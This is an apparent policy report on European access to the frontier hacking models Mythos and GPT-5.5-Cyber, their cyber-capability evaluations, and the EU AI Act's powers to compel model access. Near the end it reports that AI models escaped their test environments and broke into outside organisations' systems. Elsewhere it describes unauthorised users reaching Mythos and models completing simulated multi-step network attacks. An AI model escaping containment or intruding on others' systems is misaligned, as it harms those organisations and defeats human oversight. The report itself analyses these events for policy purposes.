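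They also don't show that Mythos was better at finding flaws than earlier models. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, so organisations began searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The startup AISLE reported that even some small models that anyone can download could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

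Reports from Anthropic's partners were mostly favourable. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos as highly as elite human researchers, although the model found no entirely new types of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks wrote that leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found that Mythos could combine several minor flaws into a serious one. This helped Cloudflare decide which minor flaws to fix first.

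Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models had been too. It thought Mythos's practical advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were dangerous. None of this evidence directly compares Mythos with GPT-5.5 on the same code.

### Could Europe protect itself equally well with GPT-5.5?

Raconteur claimed, based on AISI's scores, that GPT-5.5 would protect Europe as well as Mythos. The claim has some merit because a hospital or bank most needs to find its security flaws, and the evidence that Mythos is better is weakest for that task. European organisations could also get GPT-5.5, which made it more useful to them than a slightly stronger model they could not use.

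But skill at exploits also helps defenders, and is probably partly why Mythos raised few false alarms. A small security team with hundreds of suspected flaws to check would save a lot of time if the model could pick out the dangerous ones.

Two models with similar scores may also find different flaws. Each could solve 70% of a set of challenges but fail on a different 30%. If the same is true of real software, an attacker with Mythos or a similar model could find flaws that GPT-5.5 had missed. A defender would ideally use both models, as many American companies could.

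AISI also did not test the models as ordinary customers use them. For AISI's pre-release work on GPT-5.5, OpenAI provided a version that refused fewer requests and another close to the one on sale. A European company with a standard account would have met refusals on some of the same work, and would have needed OpenAI's approval as a verified defender to get close to the performance AISI measured.

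AISI published its scores for GPT-5.5 a week before the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber opened, but they are a reasonable guide to the Cyber version's ability because the two models differ mainly in how much they refuse. OpenAI recommended that most security teams start with GPT-5.5 under Trusted Access and move to the Cyber version only if GPT-5.5 still refused authorised work. Lack of access to GPT-5.5-Cyber may therefore have mattered little to an ordinary bank.

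Results also depend on how much computing an organisation can pay for. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimates that the best models could complete tasks that take a person roughly 2 hours, with 80% reliability. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased that to roughly 14 hours. One attempt at AISI's simulated network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. A bank could easily afford many such attempts, but searching all the software in a national health service would take far more, along with people to check the results. Anthropic gave Glasswing's partners credits to help with the cost.

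So Raconteur's claim is stronger than the evidence supports. A European company with approved access, enough computing power and staff to act on the findings could probably have found many of the flaws Mythos would have found, but the number it would have missed is unknown.

The AI Office wanted to supervise Anthropic's model, so GPT-5.5 was no substitute. Testing GPT-5.5 could show roughly how skilled at hacking the best models had become, but not how Mythos behaved, how well Anthropic's safeguards worked or what a newer version of Mythos could do. AISI's May results had just shown how much capabilities could change between versions.

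### Later models have overtaken both

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days later, so the estimate was far too long even if GPT-5.5 was not quite as good.

AISI also uses this measure of task length to track progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, could reliably complete challenges that took a human expert about 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both performed well above that trend. AISI did not know whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of faster growth. METR, a research non-profit, found a similar doubling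 time of 4.2 months for software engineering tasks.

These estimates are rough. Only six of AISI's challenges take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of them, so the set can no longer measure the limits of the models' abilities. The longest takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate is partly an extrapolation. The 4.7-month figure also comes from tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. In later work on computing budgets, AISI found that the growth trend for models from the past year was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million.

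By July, four publicly released closed-weight models had completed the 32-step attack, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by AISI and its American counterpart. The best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. The strongest American models completed 28.5 steps on average, compared with about 22 for Mythos and GPT-5.5 in April.

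The models ENISA was testing in September belonged to this later generation. Mythos 5 scored 36.7% on CyScenarioBench, a modest improvement on Mythos Preview's 29.2%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 92% for GPT-5.5. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Anthropic had meanwhile moved on to Mythos 5.1, which matched or beat Mythos 5 across Anthropic's own hacking tests.

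Models that anyone can download were catching up too. In July AISI estimated that the best of those it had tested were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It cautioned that this did not predict whether they would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. Later that month Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, as the pre-release GPT-5.5 had done in April. Kimi K3 was much weaker at exploits. On ExploitBench, AISI and CAISI found that the best models gained full control of the target program for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none.

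## How Anthropic and OpenAI decided who got access

Anthropic picked the organisations that could use Mythos Preview, whereas OpenAI let defenders apply for its less restricted models and vetted the applicants. A European bank could therefore apply to OpenAI, but to get Mythos it had to persuade Anthropic, which was discussing new users with the US government.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic named eleven launch partners, all based in the United States, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. It also gave Mythos to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, could apply through a separate programme. In its launch announcement, Anthropic did not offer banks, governments or regulators a way to apply.

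The main criterion was how much damage an attack on an organisation's software could do. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion favours the makers of widely used software, many of them American companies. ENISA does not make such software, and the software a medium-sized European bank writes mostly serves the bank's customers.

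Members could use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic expected them to search source code, test finished programs without seeing the code, secure the devices on their networks and attack their own systems to find weak points. Anthropic's launch announcement did not cover which requests the model would still refuse or what records the company would keep. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and it therefore relied on choosing its users carefully.

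Anthropic relaxed its rules on sharing findings in May. Members had initially asked for confidentiality, partly because they feared that attackers would target them, and Anthropic had written it into their agreements. In *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, Babu (2026) reported for Reuters that Anthropic began telling members in the week of 11 May that they could generally share findings, tools and code at their own discretion. This included sharing with other companies, regulators, government agencies and the press, provided members followed the usual norms for disclosing flaws responsibly. An American bank could now warn ENISA about a flaw, although ENISA had no right to that information.

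On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the original 50 or so, bringing the total to about 200. The new organisations included power, water, healthcare and communications providers, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. Anthropic declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

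### What a code review would cost

Once Anthropic's $100 million in credits ran out, Glasswing's members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

At about 10 tokens a line, a payment system with a million lines of code comes to 10 million tokens, which would cost a bank $250 to read once. A thorough review means going back to the same files many times. Twenty readings would cost $5,000, and another 10 million tokens of notes, test programs and reports would cost $1,250, for a total of $6,250. Even if this estimate is ten times too low, a bank can easily afford $62,500. If the first 50 members had shared the credits equally, each could have paid for about 320 reviews at $6,250.

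Money therefore did not keep European banks and authorities out. Checking and fixing the results takes far more effort than running the model. By 22 May Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Many of the reports were recent, so the number of patches was bound to rise. But a small hospital with no security staff would struggle to use even a free list of flaws.

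### Trusted Access for Cyber

In late April, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) set out the company's plan to base each user's level of access on trust, the need for the work and how many other people the user could protect. Someone securing a personal project would get the lowest level, and a company that defends thousands of others would get one of the highest. OpenAI gave priority to security firms, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and the financial sector. Many small hospitals and water utilities could not run such models themselves, so OpenAI intended to reach them through intermediaries.

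Once OpenAI has vetted and approved a user, its models refuse fewer requests to:

- find suspected flaws and decide which matter most
- study malicious software
- take apart a finished program to see how it works
- write rules that detect attacks
- check that a patch works

For GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses even fewer requests, OpenAI requires stronger verification, limits the approved uses and monitors more closely for misuse. It still blocks activities such as stealing passwords and keeps its rules on secure logins.

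OpenAI monitors use in real time and reviews it afterwards, comparing suspicious activity with intelligence about known attackers. If it detects abuse, it can tighten the filters, reduce the user's quota, require a new login, move the user to a lower access level or remove access altogether. The April plan gives no period for keeping records. The May announcement of GPT-5.5-Cyber contains no general rule on sharing findings, although it describes reporting flaws privately to developers as one legitimate use.

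### Anthropic's published rules since October

Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's system on 6 October, when it expanded its Cyber Verification Program and began accepting applications for Mythos 5.1 through it. Glasswing's existing members moved into the highest of three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the rules as of December.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main permitted work | User limit | Target for a decision |
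|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, confirming flaws | None by default for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems, building exploits | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

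Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and describe their security work. For Red Team Access, they also provide evidence of skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report, and confirm that they run background checks. A government team can qualify this way. But none of the tiers is for measuring how dangerous the model is, so the programme gives the AI Office no obvious route to evaluation access.

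Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and election interference. It normally keeps data on how participants use the models to look for misuse, and its staff may review what the automated filters flag. This matters to a public authority because its requests could contain confidential code or details of unfixed flaws. Some organisations are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

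Approval covers an organisation's work on its own systems and independent research that it discloses responsibly. Work for customers needs separate approval. If Anthropic applied the same rule to public bodies, ENISA might need separate approval to check a member state's systems.

### Who got in outside the United States

| Organisation | When | Position |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | April 2026 | Tested Mythos Preview |
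| NATO | June 2026 | Reported among Glasswing's new members |
| Samsung, SK Telecom and South Korea's internet security agency | June 2026 | Confirmed that they would join |
| ENISA | Offer by early June 2026 | Testing Mythos 5 by September |
| A few banks in Britain | By mid-July 2026 | Mainly the British operations of American lenders |
| Large British lenders | Mid-July 2026 | Still waiting, with no timetable |

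The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported in April that British authorities were already testing the model while their EU counterparts knew almost nothing about it. But in September, Anthropic reportedly left the UK's AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

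According to one anonymous source quoted by the Financial Times, the June newcomers included organisations in seven EU countries: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeated the list. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) also relied on the Financial Times for NATO's membership, while CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI* listed NATO among the organisations that had confirmed they would join. Ten days later, a US export order disrupted the expansion.

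Reports conflict on when British banks got access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that on 16 April Pip White, Anthropic's head for northern Europe, promised British financial institutions access "in the next week". But the Financial Times' *UK in talks with Anthropic over Mythos access for banks* described a wider British rollout as still under discussion with the government. Milliken's *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* (2026) quoted the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, as saying on 29 May that access "hasn't happened yet". Three days later, The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* reported that British financial institutions had recently gained access.

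In July, Harriet Rees, a bank executive who advises the British government on AI, told Reuters that only a very small number of banks in Britain had access to Mythos, mainly the British operations of American lenders (Seers, *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*). The big British lenders did not have it, so White's promise in April had not come true for them. Britain's real advantage over the EU that spring was AISI's evaluation access.

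Banks in the EU were similarly disappointed. On 21 April, three sources told Reuters that Anthropic planned to give the banks access to Mythos within days or weeks (*Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say*, 2026). Eurozone ministers were still asking for access in early May.

### Why no EU body had Mythos in May

Anthropic said it kept Mythos Preview from the public because it feared misuse, but it gave no public reason specific to the EU. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had even said that the company was keen to share the model with governments allied to the US, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*.

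The fear of misuse is well founded, since AISI's tests confirmed that the model could carry out long attacks. That fear explains why Anthropic limited access to selected users, but not why it chose American banks and a British institute over EU bodies. A better explanation for its choices in April is that Anthropic began with the owners of widely used software, and an EU agency was not an obvious candidate.

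There is good evidence that the White House slowed the expansion from the end of April. An administration official told Bloomberg that the government opposed Anthropic's plan to add roughly 70 organisations (Lowenkron and Anderson, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*). The plan would have brought the total to 120 (The Star, *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*, 2026). Unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal that officials worried Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's own work. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who thought Anthropic had less capacity than its rivals, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

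In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson rejected the concern about capacity, saying "Compute is not a constraint", and added that the company was talking to the government about "bringing additional parties in". Both the company and the government thus confirmed that Washington had a say in who joined. Anthropic also had reason to avoid another quarrel, because it was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models.

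Bailey's account is consistent with this. He said that Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis, but that access had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration". He could not explain why the process differed between companies. When Anthropic expanded access in June, it said it had worked closely with the US government for several weeks. It added twice as many organisations as the White House had opposed adding in April.

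This evidence does not show that Washington blocked the EU. None of the officials in these reports named an EU body among the 70 organisations, and Bailey was talking about British banks. The objection came three weeks after Anthropic had chosen its first users, so it cannot explain that choice.

The unauthorised access in April is a weaker explanation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online chat group got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026). The group guessed the model's online location from what it knew about Anthropic's earlier models, helped by details that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. According to SiliconANGLE's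 *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), Bloomberg's source supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration, and said that the group had not used the model for hacking.

Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that the access had affected its own systems or spread beyond the contractor's environment, according to IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). Anthropic evidently still wanted more users, as it was pressing to add 70 organisations about a week after the incident became public, though the incident may have made everyone more cautious.

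A lack of secure arrangements on the EU side better explains why the EU lacked access to Mythos in the summer than why it lacked access in May. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic and ENISA still had to agree on secure terms after the offer, but nobody has said on record that poor EU security delayed the offer itself. Secure terms can be demanding. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert recommend giving outside testers only the access and data they need, for a limited time. They also warn that security concerns should not prevent important safety tests.

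Anthropic most likely passed over EU bodies in April because it started with major software makers, and talks with Washington then probably delayed the next round. Fear of misuse led to both steps.

### Why OpenAI made its offer

OpenAI's stated reason was that attackers would get powerful tools anyway, so defenders needed them quickly. It had published this argument by the end of April in a plan that also promised to extend access to democratic allies, and its offer to the EU in May was consistent with that plan. George Osborne told the BBC that the company did not want to "hide" GPT-5.5-Cyber away, but it had to be "in the hands of the right people", according to *UK banks blocked from cyber AI tool Mythos get offer*.

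There is also good evidence that rivalry with Anthropic was one of OpenAI's motives. OpenAI's April plan criticised limiting such models to "a very small number of approved partners", which described Glasswing without naming it. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". OpenAI then offered GPT-5.5-Cyber in places where people were complaining that they could not get Mythos. In Britain it gave the model to Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide, while NatWest and Santander had it under existing agreements. It also offered the model to financial organisations in the EU, Japan and Canada, as DIGIT reported.

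According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), selective access let both companies keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals while making money from the models, at a time when both were considering selling shares to the public. This gives some support to Altman's charge of marketing against Anthropic, but he was a competitor, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber too. Commercial interest and concern about misuse can both lead a company to release a model in stages.

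The Commission was also considering whether to classify ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as a service big enough to face the strictest duties. This gave OpenAI a reason to want the Commission's goodwill, but only the timing suggests that this motivated its offer to ENISA. The classification depends mainly on how many people in the EU use a service, so a generous offer could do little to prevent it. Goodwill might have mattered more to how the Commission later enforced the rules.

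### Narrow or wide release

Both companies kept their most permissive models from the public. They disagreed about how many defenders to let in and how soon.

Anthropic argued that limiting access to a small group gave defenders a head start. If the makers of operating systems and browsers find flaws first, their patches protect everyone who installs them. Giving many more people access would also raise the risk of a leak. David Lindner, head of security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access through the first 40 companies, which made a leak almost inevitable. Maintainers were also already struggling to keep up, so more searching could just lengthen the list of unfixed flaws.

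But fixing shared software solves only part of the problem, because a patch for Linux does not fix a program that a hospital or bank wrote for itself. GPT-5.5 followed within weeks, so the head start was also short. Anthropic accepted much of this argument in June, when it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

OpenAI's case for wide release rests on that need. Criminals will not wait for approved access, and they can already do damage with weaker models. If only a small group had access, defenders outside it would have to counter better attacks with older tools. The best reply is that vetting establishes who people are more reliably than what they will do, and that every approved organisation adds logins that someone could steal. Wide access also helps organisations with skilled staff first, which OpenAI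 recognised when it planned to reach small hospitals through intermediaries.

The strength of each argument depends on how well filters can distinguish defence from attack. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed strong enough safeguards for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public, which it could do partly because its filters block too much. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the filters were deliberately conservative and would catch some legitimate security work. Such filters protect the public from misuse, but they also mean that many defenders need special access.

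The case for limiting access to a very small group was strongest in April, when Mythos was new and nobody knew how soon a rival would match it, but had weakened by late May. National cyber authorities and large banks with good security posed little more risk than the American companies already using the model, and they had their own systems to protect. By October, Anthropic was accepting applications from individual researchers.

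Paul Timmers, a professor at KU Leuven in Belgium and a former Commission official, told Schaefer that selective distribution creates "a bottleneck for access to this power" and could affect Europe's technological sovereignty. His objection also applies to OpenAI, which gave access to more Europeans than Anthropic did but still chose which ones and could reverse its decisions.

The Commission has complained that the companies' criteria are opaque, and it plans to develop European ones. The complaint was fair in May, when OpenAI had published some conditions without explaining how it weighed them and Anthropic had published little beyond its interest in critical software. Anthropic's later rules are much clearer about the documents an applicant needs, but they leave the company a lot of discretion. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists possible reasons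 for refusal, including an organisation's "legal and regulatory environment" and the risk that someone could compel it to give others access. Anthropic probably had authoritarian governments in mind, but the wording could also cover a regulator with its own legal powers.

Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Yet the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, was reportedly among the first to receive Mythos, and TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* linked the model to plans for attacks as well as defence. ENISA may use Mythos only for defence. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new applicant for the highest tier, including any European power company that wants to test its grid at that level.

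## What EU law lets the Commission demand

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to order an AI company to give the Commission and its appointed experts access to a model for testing, and to fine the company if it refuses. In May, the Commission could only request access. The power covers only this testing, so it does not help a bank that wants to use Mythos to check its own software. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to models that a company is still testing.

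Article 92 of the Act lets the EU compel access to a model, although it did not yet apply in May. Article 55 lists what companies must do with their own models, such as testing them, and gives the Commission no right to use a model. Coverage of Mythos often wrongly describes Article 55 as the access power, or claims that the Act gives the EU no way to compel access.

| Article of the AI Act | Subject | Applies from |
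|---|---|---|
| 55 | Duties of companies whose models pose systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| 91 | Requests for documents and information | 2 August 2026 |
| 92 | Evaluations, including access to the model | 2 August 2026 |
| 93 | Measures a company must take, up to withdrawing a model | 2 August 2026 |
| 101 | Fines | 2 August 2026 |

### Why the Commission could only ask in May

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) came into effect in stages, set out in Article 113. Companies' duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began in August 2026. Until then, the Commission could not demand documents, order access or impose a fine, even if a company broke the rules.

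*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission planned to rely on a panel of independent scientists during that year. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk. An alert could prompt the AI Office to look into Mythos, but would not oblige Anthropic to give anyone access to it.

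Officials were open about waiting for August. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told a Parliament hearing on 6 May that Anthropic would have to come under her office's jurisdiction on 2 August to operate in the EU, LaCasse reported. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson, said that after that date "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access". Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, later told an MEP that requests for information and, where necessary, access would become mandatory, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

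Sioli's statement about Anthropic is hard to dispute because the company sells other models in Europe. Regnier's promise is specifically about Mythos, and depends on whether the Act applies to that model at all.

### What companies must do under Article 55

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the risks include cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model. A model that can break into a company network by itself is therefore an obvious candidate for this category.

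The provider, which is the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including any that arise while the company is developing the model
- keep records of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
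- protect the model, and the computers that hold it, against theft and attack

The company does all of this itself or hires others to do it. If Anthropic tested Mythos thoroughly, reduced the risks and kept it secure, it could comply with Article 55 without giving officials access to the model.

### Requests for information

An official who doubts that a company is complying would normally start with Article 91, which lets the Commission request the documents the company has to keep about its model and anything else needed to assess compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline, and warn the company that it can be fined for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first.

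In May, the Commission could have used this power to ask Anthropic for its full results on Mythos's hacking capabilities and its account of how outsiders gained access to the model in April. Anthropic had supplied some information voluntarily, but it chose what to include.

The weakness of Article 91 is that the company writes the answers itself. The threat of a fine discourages lying, but a company can also be mistaken about what its model can do. AISI's scores for Mythos rose sharply between two versions, so an official who had only the older version's documents would have underestimated the newer one.

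### Evaluations with access to the model

Article 92 lets the AI Office run its own tests on a model on two grounds (European Commission, *Article 92*). It can check whether a company is complying with the Act, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. This second ground does not require a prior request for information, and the words "in particular" suggest that it does not require an alert either. In both cases the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

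The Commission has to give reasons and set a deadline when it requests access. Wanting to see what a model can do would not be a sufficient reason, nor would wanting to use it to find flaws in the Commission's own software.

The Act itself mentions access through an API (a connection that lets software send requests to the model) and through other technical means, including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted on 20 July, is much more specific. The Commission can ask for:

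- the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model
- access to the infrastructure that hosts it
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test
- "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider"

The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed, so that a company cannot technically comply by providing access that is too slow for serious testing. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

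These rules fill most of the gaps in OpenAI's voluntary offer. Under the regulation, a company must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. OpenAI would therefore have to lift its block on credential theft if the AI Office wanted to test for that skill on a practice network. The Commission can also make a company stop logging the tests where confidentiality requires it, since the logs could show the company which weaknesses the regulator was looking for.

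The access the Commission requests must be appropriate to the aim of the evaluation, which gives companies grounds to object to excessive requests. For most hacking tests, a login with the filters off should be enough. A request for the weights of Mythos would be hard to justify unless the test needed them. If the weights leaked from the Commission, the harm would be far worse than from a stolen password, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power could run the model without the company's filters.

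The Commission may appoint outside experts to test models. It can pick members of the scientific panel directly, and normally finds others through an open call. It must consider whether an expert has had contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible, but few people can test a model like Mythos, and many of them work for or with the companies. Irregular, for instance, has run tests for both OpenAI and Anthropic. A company may send the Commission its objections to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

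### Measures and fines

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission require a company to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability, or have the company withdraw or recall it. For example, it could use these powers to make a company strengthen the filters on a public model. The AI Office may again talk to the company first, and the Commission can make any commitments the company offers legally binding.

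In urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, even before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission can do this if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

Fines come under the European Commission's *Article 101*. The maximum is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a company had a turnover of €20 billion. The maximum would be:

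€20 billion × 0.03 = €600 million

For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be only €6 million, so the maximum fine would be €15 million. The 3% limit is higher only when turnover exceeds €500 million. The Commission can fine a company for breaking its duties under the Act, failing to answer a request for information or answering it misleadingly, ignoring a required measure, or refusing access to a model. It must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the fine must be proportionate, so the fine for a first refusal by a company that otherwise cooperates would probably be much lower than the maximum.

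Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The company can appeal a fine to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has to impose the fine within five years of the conduct, but each new step in its investigation restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years.

None of these articles lets officials seize a copy of a model. If Anthropic refused access to Mythos, the Commission could make the refusal expensive and threaten Anthropic's business in Europe. That is a strong threat to a company with many European customers, but it is much weaker if the US government has forbidden the company to share the model, as it did for a time in June.

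### Has a model for selected partners reached the EU market?

The duties in Article 55 fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, which the Act defines as making it available there for the first time. A company makes a model available when, as part of a commercial activity, it supplies the model for others to use or distribute in the EU, even for free, according to the definition in SpringLex's annotated copy of the Act, *Article 93 Power to request measures*.

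That definition does not require a public release. One customer could be enough, and free credits would not exempt Anthropic. Project Glasswing looks like commercial activity, because its members were searching software that they sell or run, and Anthropic had published the prices they would pay once the credits ran out. Anthropic could still argue that the project was a research collaboration.

It is less clear whether anyone received Mythos Preview for use in the EU. The eleven launch partners that Anthropic named in April were all based in the United States. Some have large European offices, and staff there may have used the model, but that possibility is a weak basis for a legal case. Patches that partners produced with the model did reach Europe, and the Act covers some foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU. But that rule concerns systems built on models, while the duties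 in Article 55 concern the models themselves. Based on what is publicly known, Anthropic had a good argument in May that Mythos Preview was not on the EU market.

Anthropic's argument became weaker in June, when it reportedly admitted organisations in seven EU countries. If even one of them used Mythos Preview for its business, Anthropic had very probably placed the model on the EU market. It is unclear how many did so before the US export order ten days later.

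The Commission has a better argument for Mythos 5, one that does not depend on who was in Glasswing. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and makes that system available. If Anthropic offers Fable 5 in the EU, as it does its other public models, the underlying model is on the EU market. Anthropic could reply that the version without hacking filters is a separate product. However, the Act regulates the model's risks, including what happens if the filters fail.

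GPT-5.5 raises no such problem because OpenAI sells it openly, and the Commission could make a similar argument about its Cyber variant.

The AI Office's legal claim on Mythos gets stronger as Anthropic gives more European organisations access to it. A company that wanted to avoid the AI Office could therefore keep its most dangerous models out of Europe, and European banks would lose a tool that their American competitors have.

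### Models still under test

In the summer, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of outside organisations. The incidents made the Act's research exemption a practical issue.

Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model similarly excludes models used "for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as SpringLex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* shows. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers argued in October that this puts testing outside the Act's scope. Their reading follows the wording closely and has a policy reason behind it, since regulating every experiment could drive research away.

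People familiar with the Commission's plans take the opposite view, telling Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Act gives this view some support too. Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks that come from developing a model, and a company can hardly manage those if it may ignore them until release. The exemption also ends when a model goes on the market, so a company could not rely on it for further tests on a model it already sold.

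The Commission has also taken a strict view of models that companies use internally. Under its 2024 guidance, a model that a company builds into its own system can be exempt from the rules if the company uses it only for inessential internal processes that do not affect people's rights, but this exception excludes models with systemic risk. The guidance is a useful precedent for the Commission, but using a model for daily work is different from testing it.

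The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned, temporary trial of an AI system outside the laboratory. The models did reach real companies' systems, but they escaped by accident, so this exclusion is only a weak further argument against applying the exemption.

For a model that nobody outside the company has used, the lawyers' reading is probably the better one. But both companies already sell models with systemic risk, and must protect those models and assess their risks. An escape from a test environment is evidence of how well they do this. So the Commission can probably demand information about the incidents, even if it could not fine a company for the escape itself.

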